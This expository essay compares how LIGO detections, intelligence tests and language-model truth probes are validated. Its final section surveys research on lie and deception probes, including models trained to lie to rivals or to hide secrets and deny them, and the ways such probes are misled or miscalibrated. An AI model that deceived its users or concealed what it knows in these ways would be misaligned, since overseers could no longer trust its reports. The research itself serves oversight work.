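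A hardware injection tests the whole system, from the mirrors to the software. For tests that need thousands of signals, analysts use software injections instead, adding the signals to the recorded data. Brown's *Testing the LIGO Inspiral Analysis with Hardware Injections* describes how early LIGO researchers compared the two methods to make sure software injections were adequate.

Collins's objection applies here too, because the laser exerts a force on the mirror and a real wave does not. Biwer and colleagues say that physicists understand the difference in the detector's response well, and that it matters only at high frequencies. Their answer depends on theory, but the theory by then had independent support, because astronomers timing pairs of orbiting stars had found convincing indirect evidence that the pairs were losing energy to gravitational waves. In practice, the laser is also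 too weak to imitate some signals, such as the last moments of two neutron stars merging 330 million light-years away.

LIGO's analysts estimate the false-alarm rate with a more elaborate version of Weber's delay. A wave takes at most about a hundredth of a second to travel between the two sites, so if the analysts shift one site's data by more than that, any coincidences must be accidental. They can repeat this with many different shifts to build up a long background of accidental coincidences. Hayama (2011) reports one analysis in which 200 shifts turned 24.9 days of data into 13.1 years of background. The false-alarm rate is the number of background events at least as strong as the candidate, divided by the length of the background. If two such events occurred in 13.1 years, the rate would be about one in 6.5 years.

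This method assumes that noise at one site is independent of noise at the other. If a magnetic disturbance affected both detectors at the same moment, shifting the data would separate the two signals it produced, just as it separates the two signals from a real wave. The background would then contain too few false coincidences. Analysts therefore also check microphones, magnetometers and other sensors at both sites for signs of a disturbance.

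### The blind injection of 2010

During the observing run of 2009–10, a small team had permission to plant signals without telling anyone else. On 16 September 2010, both LIGO detectors recorded what looked like a merger of two black holes or neutron stars, and the Virgo detector in Italy recorded it more faintly. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so researchers called it the Big Dog. They knew it might be a test, but they asked astronomers to search for a flash of light with telescopes and spent months on the analysis.

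According to LIGO's own account, the analysts estimated a false-alarm rate of one in 7,000 years and found no plausible fault in the instruments. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, and the collaboration voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. On 14 March 2011, with 300 people in the room, someone opened an envelope that revealed the signal had been planted.

The analysts had found the signal, but they seemed to have got its position wrong and mistaken a neutron star for a black hole. The mistakes were in the planted signal, because the team had used an outdated model of the wave and reversed the signal's sign in one detector, which made it appear to come from another part of the sky. Once the analysts allowed for these errors, they easily recovered the correct values. So a planted signal provides ground truth only if the people who planted it know exactly what they put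 in.

Another search of the same data did not count the event as a detection. It looked for short bursts of any shape, whereas the successful search compared the data with the predicted shapes of mergers. According to Hayama, the burst search estimated a false-alarm rate of one in 3.27 years for the event, which was above its threshold of one in eight years. So analysts who can find a planted merger may still miss a signal whose shape they can't predict, such as one from an exploding star.

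Recovering a planted signal shows that the detector and its analysts can find signals of that kind and strength in real noise. Planting many of them gives a detection rate, like IBM's 98 per cent, which physicists can use to judge how much it means when they find nothing. The Big Dog was a single signal, so it mainly tested how the collaboration would judge a discovery. Neither kind of test can show that real signals exist or that they resemble the planted ones, and the same limits apply when researchers plant hidden objectives in language models. To measure how often a method finds something that isn't there, physicists need time-shifted data or null controls rather than planted signals.

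### Real waves

On 14 September 2015, both LIGO detectors recorded a strong signal lasting about 0.2 seconds. In LIGO's *New Territory*, one scientist recalls assuming at first that somebody had planted the signal without telling the others. Members learned that no blind injection team existed yet and that the electronic logbook showed no injections at the time (LIGO, 2017). Biwer and colleagues confirm that LIGO made no blind injections during that observing run and had no plans for any in later ones.

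The signal matched two black holes, 36 and 29 times the mass of the Sun, merging into one of 62 solar masses. The remaining three solar masses had become gravitational waves. LIGO's staff then planted similar signals to check that the analysts could recover them. The evidence was strong, but it came from two detectors of the same design.

Evidence that was much more independent came on 17 August 2017, when LIGO and Virgo detected two neutron stars merging. About 1.7 seconds later, the Fermi satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays from the same part of the sky. Within a day, astronomers found a new point of light there, in a galaxy about 130 million light-years away. Telescopes and laser interferometers work so differently that a shared error is hard to imagine. The observation also showed the detectors responding to an event in space that other instruments confirmed, which no planted pulse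 could show for Weber's critics.

Such confirmation is rare. *GWTC-5.0* (2026), the latest catalogue from the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations (KAGRA is in Japan), lists 390 candidates up to January 2025. Astronomers have not confidently matched any of the 161 new candidates, which date from April 2024 onwards, to light or other signals. The 390 candidates are also not all certain to be real. To be included, a candidate needs at least a 50 per cent probability of coming from space according to one of four search programs, and must not fail later checks.

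The programs can disagree sharply about weak candidates. For one event in April 2024, which only the detector in Washington State recorded, one program estimated 350 equally strong false alarms a year and a 2 per cent probability that the event was real. Another estimated one false alarm in 13 years and a 98 per cent probability. In *Lurkers at the Threshold*, Williams (2026) analysed 42 weak candidates from the previous catalogue. Of these, 29 gave usable results, seven looked like noise or instrumental artefacts, and six could not be interpreted reliably.

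Physicists have also begun to use real waves to check the detectors. In September 2024 a strong signal arrived while the detector in Washington State was miscalibrated. Physicists used the signal to measure the calibration error, and the result supported the measurements they had made with the detector's own equipment. *Gravitational wave detectors can now ‘auto-tune’ their signals* (2026), from the European Gravitational Observatory, which hosts Virgo, compares the technique to correcting a singer's pitch. Physicists are using what the detectors helped them discover to improve the detectors, as Joule and Thomson did with the air thermometer. But they rely on general relativity to predict the wave's shape, so they can't treat the same signal as a fully independent test of that theory.

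## Intelligence tests and construct validity

Scores on different intelligence tests correlate fairly well, but after more than a century of research, psychologists still dispute what the tests measure. They have never had a theory of intelligence comparable to Einstein's theory of gravity, from which physicists knew what a gravitational wave should do to a detector long before they found one.

Psychologists express the agreement between two tests as a correlation. It is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 if high scores on one test go with neither high nor low scores on the other. According to *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006), scores on different mental tests always correlate positively. For example, someone who knows a lot of words will probably also be better than average at arithmetic.

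### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single attribute causes all these correlations. He called it general intelligence, or g, and thought of it as a kind of mental energy. In his model a test score has two parts, one that depends on g and one that is specific to the test. A test's correlation with g is its loading. The specific parts have nothing to do with each other, so two tests correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 would correlate as follows:

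0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

Nobody can observe g, so Spearman had to work backwards from the correlations. Three tests are too few for this, because it is usually possible to find loadings that fit three positive correlations. A fourth test makes it possible for the model to fail. If the fourth loading is 0.5, that test must correlate 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 with the first three. Writing r₁₃ for the correlation between tests 1 and 3, and so on, the model then requires

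r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃

0.48 × 0.35 = 0.30 × 0.56 = 0.168

Spearman looked for this pattern in real test results, and found it often enough to conclude that g exists.

### Validating a test without a criterion

An employer can check a hiring test by comparing applicants' scores with a criterion, such as their later job performance, without caring what the test measures. For an attribute such as intelligence or anxiety, no criterion is clearly better than the test itself. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out how to validate tests of such attributes. It called the unobservable attribute a construct, and the degree to which a test measures it became known as construct validity.

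Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. By 1955, psychologists trusted the scale more than the teachers. If a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained about how stupid he was, psychologists would accept the score and ask what was holding back his schoolwork or misleading his teachers. Cronbach and Meehl compared this to how people came to trust thermometers over their sense of touch. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because the thermometer was also supported by the kinetic theory of heat, which explained why mercury expands, and intelligence tests had no similar theory.

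Their method is to state how the construct should relate to other things, then check whether the scores fit. They called the set of expected relations a nomological network. In a made-up example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that scores correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with how much painful shocks impair people's thinking, but hardly at all with career aims or social class. These results support the anxiety interpretation and make ambition unlikely. Researchers can similarly test plain-English descriptions of a language model's activations by checking whether the descriptions vary with the input as expected.

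A correlation can also be too high. Older children should do better on an intelligence test, but Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren, since it would measure little else. They wanted researchers to estimate how much of the variation in scores the construct explains. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetical knowledge, which is supposed to be irrelevant to creativity, and 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity. Squaring the correlations gives the shared variation. At least 16 per cent of the variation in test scores is then irrelevant to creativity and roughly 36 per cent or more is relevant, so creativity explains between about 36 and 84 per cent. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers make such estimates, so the validity of many popular measures is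 unknown.

When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, which is Duhem's problem again. Varied predictions help, because one mistaken assumption is less likely to affect them all. For example, psychologists built one scale of a personality questionnaire using patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found high scores among professional actors, high school dropouts and hunters who had carelessly shot someone. Cronbach and Meehl thought any clinician who knew the scale would have guessed these results. That is some support for the scale, although it is much easier to feel that one would have guessed a result than to predict it. Cronbach and Meehl also reported that experts asked about the hunters named this scale, another one, or both, which is a fairly loose prediction.

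### Separating the trait from the method

Two tests can agree because they share a method, as several ways of preparing bacteria agreed on the mesosome. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their classmates, and the ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test for courtesy. How much the children liked a classmate overall probably affected all their ratings.

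Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially. These correlations should be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods, and ideally higher than those between different traits measured by the same method. The pattern of correlations among traits should also be the same for every method, though checking this takes at least three traits.

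In one of the better examples, staff and fellow students rated 124 psychology students. The bold figures show how well the two groups agreed on the same trait.

| | Staff: assertive | Staff: cheerful | Teammates: assertive | Teammates: cheerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff: assertive | – | | | |
| Staff: cheerful | 0.37 | – | | |
| Teammates: assertive | **0.71** | 0.35 | – | |
| Teammates: cheerful | 0.39 | **0.53** | 0.37 | – |

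This matrix passes, since 0.71 and 0.53 are higher than every other value in it. However, the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before giving their own, so the two methods were not fully independent. The students' self-ratings did not have that problem, and with them the results for cheerfulness were worse. Teammates' ratings of cheerfulness correlated 0.24 with self-ratings of cheerfulness, but 0.36 with self-ratings of assertiveness.

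The next matrix, which fails, comes from a 1936 study in which Robert Thorndike compared a test of social intelligence with a test of ordinary mental alertness. Each test had a part that relied on memory and a part about the meanings of words or expressions.

| | Social: names and faces | Alertness: learning | Social: mental states | Alertness: vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social: names and faces | – | | | |
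| Alertness: learning | 0.31 | – | | |
| Social: mental states | **0.23** | 0.35 | – | |
| Alertness: vocabulary | 0.30 | **0.58** | 0.47 | – |

The two social subtests correlate only 0.23 with each other, less than either correlates with the alertness subtests, so the full table gives no reason to think that social intelligence is a separate trait. Seen alone, the 0.23 might have looked like weak support. The alertness subtests correlate 0.58 with each other, so mental alertness easily passes the same comparison.

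The researcher still has to decide what counts as a trait and what counts as a method. Campbell and Fiske rearranged Thorndike's figures by treating memory and vocabulary as traits, and social and abstract content as two methods of measuring them. In this arrangement, the 0.47 is modest evidence for a vocabulary trait because it exceeds 0.30 and 0.35. The correlations are the same in both arrangements, so they can't show which one is right. Psychologists have since developed statistical versions of the matrix, but *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* lists ambiguity between traits and methods among the problems these versions haven't solved.

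A general factor is particularly hard to interpret. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that a general factor explained 61 per cent of the systematic variation in scores on tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge. Campbell and Fiske noted that this factor might reflect experience in workshops, which would help with both subjects, or just skill at multiple-choice questions. More varied methods could rule out the multiple-choice explanation, but they could not show whether what remained was one ability or many.

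### The same correlations without a general factor

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, had raised that doubt decades earlier. Spearman had argued by elimination. If each test used only abilities of its own, the correlations would be zero. If tests fell into separate groups, they would correlate highly within a group and hardly at all between groups. Neither pattern matched the data, so Spearman concluded that the tests shared a general factor, g. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), Thomson replied that Spearman had overlooked the possibility that the groups overlap.

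Thomson demonstrated this with dice. Each die stood for one factor in a boy's mind, and a test score was the total of the dice assigned to that test. Ten tests shared 36 dice in various combinations, and another 109 dice each belonged to a single test. No die counted towards more than five tests, so there was no general factor. Thomson and his students threw all 145 dice 36 times, to represent a class of 36 boys, and calculated the correlations. The results passed Spearman's check for a general factor. Thomson had also worked out the correlations in theory and compared them with those of a similar set that did contain a general factor. The two sets of correlations differed by 0.016 on average, and he estimated that telling them apart would require testing over a thousand boys.

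Thomson had chosen this arrangement of dice deliberately, so it showed only that Spearman's check could be fooled. He later developed a version that needs no careful arrangement. Suppose the mind contains N independent elements, and each test draws on a random share of them. If two tests use shares p₁ and p₂, they use p₁N and p₂N elements, and on average p₁p₂N of these are the same. When every element counts equally, the correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

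r₁₂ = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

With 10,000 elements and shares of 0.36 and 0.49, the tests use 3,600 and 4,900 elements and have about 1,764 in common. The correlation is 1,764 / 4,200, or 0.42. A third test with a share of 0.64 gives

√(0.36 × 0.49) = 0.42

√(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.48

√(0.49 × 0.64) = 0.56

These are exactly the correlations that Spearman's model gave for loadings of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. A fourth test with a share of 0.25 has correlations of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 with the first three, so the correlations also satisfy Spearman's equation. Testing more people would make the correlations more precise but would not help to choose between the models.

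Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson merely cut g into pieces. Any element can help with any test, so each is already a small piece of general ability, and the shares are Spearman's loadings in another form. This argument has some merit, since the total of a person's 10,000 elements would correlate 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 with the three tests, just as g would. But in Thomson's model the individual elements produce the test scores, and the total only summarises them. Two people with the same total could be strong in completely different elements.

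Thomson never ruled out g. In 1916 he warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction, and in 1950 he wrote that his objections would disappear if psychologists accepted that factors might be no more real than an average or a cost-of-living index. According to Tredoux, he dropped this and other concessions from the next edition of his book.

Other evidence might help to decide. Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen objected that some very narrow tests load highly on g, even though such tests should draw on few elements. They also noted that brain damage sometimes harms one specific ability, whereas losing shared elements should harm many abilities. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that the findings behind these objections are robust.

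Van der Maas had meanwhile proposed a third explanation, mutualism, which he and his co-authors introduced with an analogy to lakes. Suppose lakes with clean water also tend to have more fish and more kinds of plants. A statistician could extract a general factor of lake quality, but a biologist would probably explain the correlations by how water, fish and plants affect each other. Mental skills may also affect each other as they develop. A better memory helps a child learn words, for example, and knowing more words makes things easier to remember.

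In the model, each skill x grows at a rate a towards a limit K, and the other skills help it along:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + (aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ) × Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Here Mᵢⱼ is the strength of skill j's effect on skill i, and the sum covers all the other skills. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Suppose the two skills are memory and vocabulary, and M is 0.2 in both directions. A child with a limit of 100 for each skill will reach 125 in both. A second child with the same vocabulary limit but a memory limit of 110 will reach about 135 in memory and 127 in vocabulary. The second child's vocabulary is larger only because of a better memory. If the two limits vary equally and independently across children, the adult skills will correlate 0.38, even though they have no common cause. With many skills that all help each other equally, the model implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal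 loadings.

Gilles Gignac objected that g is already stable at age three, when mutual help should have had little time to work. Van der Maas and a colleague replied that Gignac's main premise was wrong. The three explanations are compatible, and van der Maas and colleagues suggest that all may be partly right.

### Whether the attribute has to exist

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argued that psychologists had paid too much attention to correlations. On their definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this condition because hotter water makes the mercury expand further. An intelligence test can be a valid measure of g if Spearman was right, but not if Thomson or van der Maas was right, because then there is no g to cause the scores,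 even though the correlations are the same. The score would then be more like an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing without causing them to do well.

Regnault's approach to thermometers is little help here. When two tests disagree, the single-value principle implies that one must be wrong only if both measure the same attribute, and psychologists dispute whether they do. Borsboom and colleagues recommend studying how the attribute produces the scores. Cronbach and Meehl had suggested something similar when they advised researchers to watch people taking a test. A low mathematics score, for example, means something different if students misread the questions than if they couldn't do the mathematics. But Cronbach and Meehl treated evidence about how scores are produced as one kind among many, while Borsboom and colleagues put it at the centre.

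Researchers have not yet established what produces g, the general factor in intelligence test scores. Psychologists have proposed processing speed, working memory and brain size, among other sources, but none has won general acceptance. Even a successful explanation might not describe what happens inside one person. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a cause of differences between people need not operate within any individual. A general factor in a population's scores therefore does not imply that each brain contains a general-intelligence module.

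The causal definition can be right even though nobody can check directly whether an unobservable attribute exists, because it defines what validity is rather than how to find out whether a test is valid. Psychologists who accept the definition will still need correlations and experiments as evidence.

A better reply is that many uses of a test don't depend on g. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", and Kane later took a similar view. A school that wants to know which children will probably need extra help can check whether low scores predict later difficulties. Some researchers defend g on similar grounds, arguing that it predicts success in education and at work, whatever it is. This justifies using the tests for such predictions but gives little reason to believe in g. Suppose a job draws on a quarter of Thomson's elements.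 His three tests would then correlate 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 with performance in the job, the same as if the tests and the job depended on g.

Prediction also becomes less reliable when circumstances change. Cronbach and Meehl noted that counsellors often have to advise people about situations where nobody has measured a correlation, so they have to rely on some idea of what the test measures. Similarly, if coaching improves children's scores but not their schoolwork, a test that used to predict their grades will stop doing so. Donald Campbell later generalised this into a principle now known as Campbell's law, that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it (quoted in Roman Morawski's foreword to *Measurement Across the Sciences*, Mari, Wilson and Maul, 2023).

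## Probes that look for what a language model takes to be true

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a language model's activations. To build one for truth, researchers usually run the model on statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", record the activations, and train the probe to separate the true statements from the false ones. They must first label each statement as true or false, which they can't do when nobody knows the answer. The labels also reflect what people take to be true, which may differ from what the model takes to be true.

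In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a model takes to be true without using labels. They reasoned that it should at least be consistent, so if a statement counts as true, its negation should count as false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), searches the model's activations for something with this property, which they expected few other things inside a model to have.

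### Training a probe on consistency

The researchers take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They run the model on both versions and record an activation for each. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". The probe then turns each activation into a probability by multiplying its numbers by weights, adding them up and squeezing the total into the range from 0 to 1. If p1 is the probability for "Yes" and p2 the probability for "No", training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible:

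(p1 − (1 − p2))² + min(p1, p2)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything would also meet this condition, so the second term penalises indecision. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5. It is zero both for probabilities of 1 and 0 and for probabilities of 0 and 1.

Training therefore can't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both interpretations and kept the higher accuracy, which relies slightly on the correct answers. They also described a way to avoid relying on them, using statements joined by "and".

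Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for asking the models directly and 83.7 per cent for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before each new one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The probe seemed to detect what the model took to be true, independent of what it wrote. But this evidence comes from one model, because the wrong answers had little effect on most of the others.

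### Other things that are consistent

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can satisfy the loss by tracking any property that a question either has or lacks, instead of truth. For example, the probe could give 1 and 0 if the question mentions an animal, and 0 and 1 if it doesn't.

| Question | Correct answer | p1 | p2 | Loss | Probe's answer |
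|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The loss is as low as it can be, even though half the answers are wrong. A probe can reach this minimum using any property, because the loss compares each answer only with the opposite answer to the same question. It doesn't compare answers to different questions, so a probe can classify cats as both mammals and reptiles without increasing the loss.

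Farquhar and colleagues also proved that reversing any probe's answers to any chosen questions leaves the loss unchanged. Reversing an answer means replacing each of its probabilities with 1 minus itself, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. (The proof uses a corrected loss, because the original slightly favours low probabilities.) A probe can therefore pass the consistency test without tracking truth, just as Thomson's dice passed Spearman's check without a general factor.

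The proofs don't show which probe the training will find. A simple probe can only pick up properties that stand out in the activations, and truth might stand out most. To find out, Farquhar and colleagues trained probes to judge whether film reviews were positive, using DeepMind's Chinchilla model. The probes did well on ordinary reviews. But when the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing, and many of the probes predicted the added word perfectly.

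They trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights, and some found the random word while others did not. Regnault's comparability test would have caught this, because instruments of one type disagreed about the same object. The researchers then replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's, and they did not split into two groups, so the comparability test would have missed this failure. The probes may not even have tracked Alice's opinion, because they could simply have detected whether the last word of the prompt matched the word that Alice used.

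In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice answering other questions but not the one being tested. She answered correctly except on questions about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer on companies, as Alice would have, while staying accurate on other topics.

A much simpler method ignores consistency and looks for the direction in which the "Yes" and "No" activations differ most. It gave mostly the same answers as CCS. This agreement is weak evidence that either method finds what the model takes to be true, because both start from the same pairs of activations, much as the early sightings of mesosomes started from the same fixative. It also suggests that the consistency requirement had little effect on CCS's answers.

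Burns suggested that a model might contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different groups believe. Researchers would also need evidence other than consistency to pick the right feature.

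*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) introduces a way to calculate a similar probe directly. The probe performs about as well and doesn't depend on random starting weights, so repeated runs no longer produce conflicting probes. But there is still nothing in the calculation that would pick out truth rather than Alice's opinion.

Natural distractions can also mislead these methods. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and related methods on Meta's Llama 3.1. When a prompt mentioned that someone agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly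 all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Canavan and colleagues could see these failures because they had the correct answers, which someone using such a method on questions beyond human ability would not have.

### Four criteria for belief

Judging whether a probe reads what a model believes requires first defining what counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four criteria in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, each of which an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They leave open the possibility that nothing in a language model meets the criteria.

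*Accuracy* requires the readings to be mostly right about things the model can be expected to know. Researchers can test this on where cities are, but not on string theory or free will. On settled questions, truth also coincides with other properties, such as being easy to check online. An early probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell was over 80 per cent accurate on common facts, but its training statements never included the word "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent.

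*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found a more extreme version of this error. It measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one gets 0. In the early layers of a model, probes that were nearly perfect on simple facts scored about 0 on the negated versions. The problem went away in the middle layers.

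*Coherence* requires the readings to be logically consistent and to stay the same when someone rephrases a statement. Researchers can test it without knowing any answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. This made CCS attractive, but Farquhar's results show how little coherence establishes. Adding more logical rules would not help much, because a probe that tracked "most Westerners believe this" instead of truth would nearly satisfy those too.

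*Uniformity* requires the same method of reading a model to work across subjects, from geography to job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this is partly for the convenience of whoever uses the probe. A model could track truth differently in every subject, but then a probe tested on cities couldn't be relied on for anything else.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output. Suppose someone asks what to take on a walk in the rain, and the model recommends an umbrella. If a researcher alters the state so that "umbrellas keep people dry" reads as false, the model should recommend something else. This is the hardest criterion to test in general, because a helpful model and a deceptive one would act differently on the same belief.

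Researchers can test a probe for accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, but only the coherence test extends to questions without known answers. Testing accuracy and uniformity requires labelled examples, and testing use requires predicting what a model with a given belief would do.

### What labels teach a probe

Most current probes for truth or deception use labels. Some researchers label simple statements as true or false. Others tell a model to be honest or to deceive, and label its activations according to the instruction. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a collection called Liars' Bench, in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got something wrong that it otherwise gets right.

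A probe can mislead even when its training labels are correct. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave models a secret value, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true value from the required answer, because the two are always the same in those conversations. With rivals they are always opposite, and there this probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B that had learned to lie to every rival. The same readings score 0.994 for the required answer, so the low score doesn't show that the models had hidden or lost the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation read the truth perfectly. It had twice as many examples, but more conversations with allies would not have resolved the ambiguity. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the second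 probe may only have read a copy of it.

In another model, Jayabahu compared two probes on the same conversations. Both scored perfectly in conversations with allies, but in conversations with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Mercury and alcohol thermometers similarly agree at the fixed points and disagree in between.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such ambiguities in eight published probes. They asked three models factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The probes had to separate the true replies from the false. Most did well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false reply followed a prompt that set up a character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore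 put both replies after the character's prompt and tried again.

They also tested whether the probes measured truth or obedience to instructions. For example, they asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROCs for four of the earlier probes and for a new one they designed.

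| What the probe learned from | Each reply after its own prompt | Both replies after the character's prompt | Correct answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive answers, each followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
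| The new mixture, including orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last column is the strongest evidence against the older probes, which nearly always scored the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. Sahoo and co-authors found that probes meant to detect how a model reasons made a related mistake and detected the format of the task instead (cited in Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026, *Decodability is Not Causality*).

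The new probe's perfect score on obedience is unsurprising, because its training included correct answers that broke an instruction. Its score of 0.976 on the test with characters is better evidence, because it never trained on them. There are probably more confusions to find. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on obedience and two similar tests, but only 0.171 when both replies followed the character's prompt.

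The right probe reading is also debatable when a model plays a flat-earther. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because it would mislead a user either way. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model might sincerely adopt a character's belief and so not be lying. A probe that follows the character would then be wrong by the first definition and right by the second. The first definition suits catching false statements, and the second suits finding out whether a model is hiding something.

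### From one setting to another

Researchers still dispute whether a model represents truth the same way across subjects. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a probe on each of several sets of questions and tested it on the others. Probes for general knowledge worked on each other's questions, but most other transfers failed. The paper describes most pairs of probes as nearly orthogonal (at right angles), but its limit was a cosine similarity of 0.5, which allows angles as small as 60 degrees. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained on all its subjects at once and found several directions that worked in all of them and others that worked in only one. These findings are compatible because training on one subject doesn't favor a general direction over one that works only for that subject, so a probe's failure elsewhere doesn't show that no general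 direction exists.

Lies that a model has learned are harder to detect than lies that a prompt asks for. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained 13 models to keep secrets. One treats the user as a woman, and uses feminine endings when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies having any idea of the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest replies, so guessing gives 0.50. A widely used kind of probe, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors introduced in 2025, had a median of 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for and 0.52 on the secrets. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

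Part of the problem was the cut-off score above which a reply counted as a lie. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the secrets, so it usually scored lies above honest replies, but the cut-off that the researchers had set on ordinary conversations no longer separated them. Coding errors can also misplace a cut-off. Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors had reported catching at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies while flagging 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the published code that set the cut-off, and correcting it reduced the 96 per cent to 73.2 per cent.

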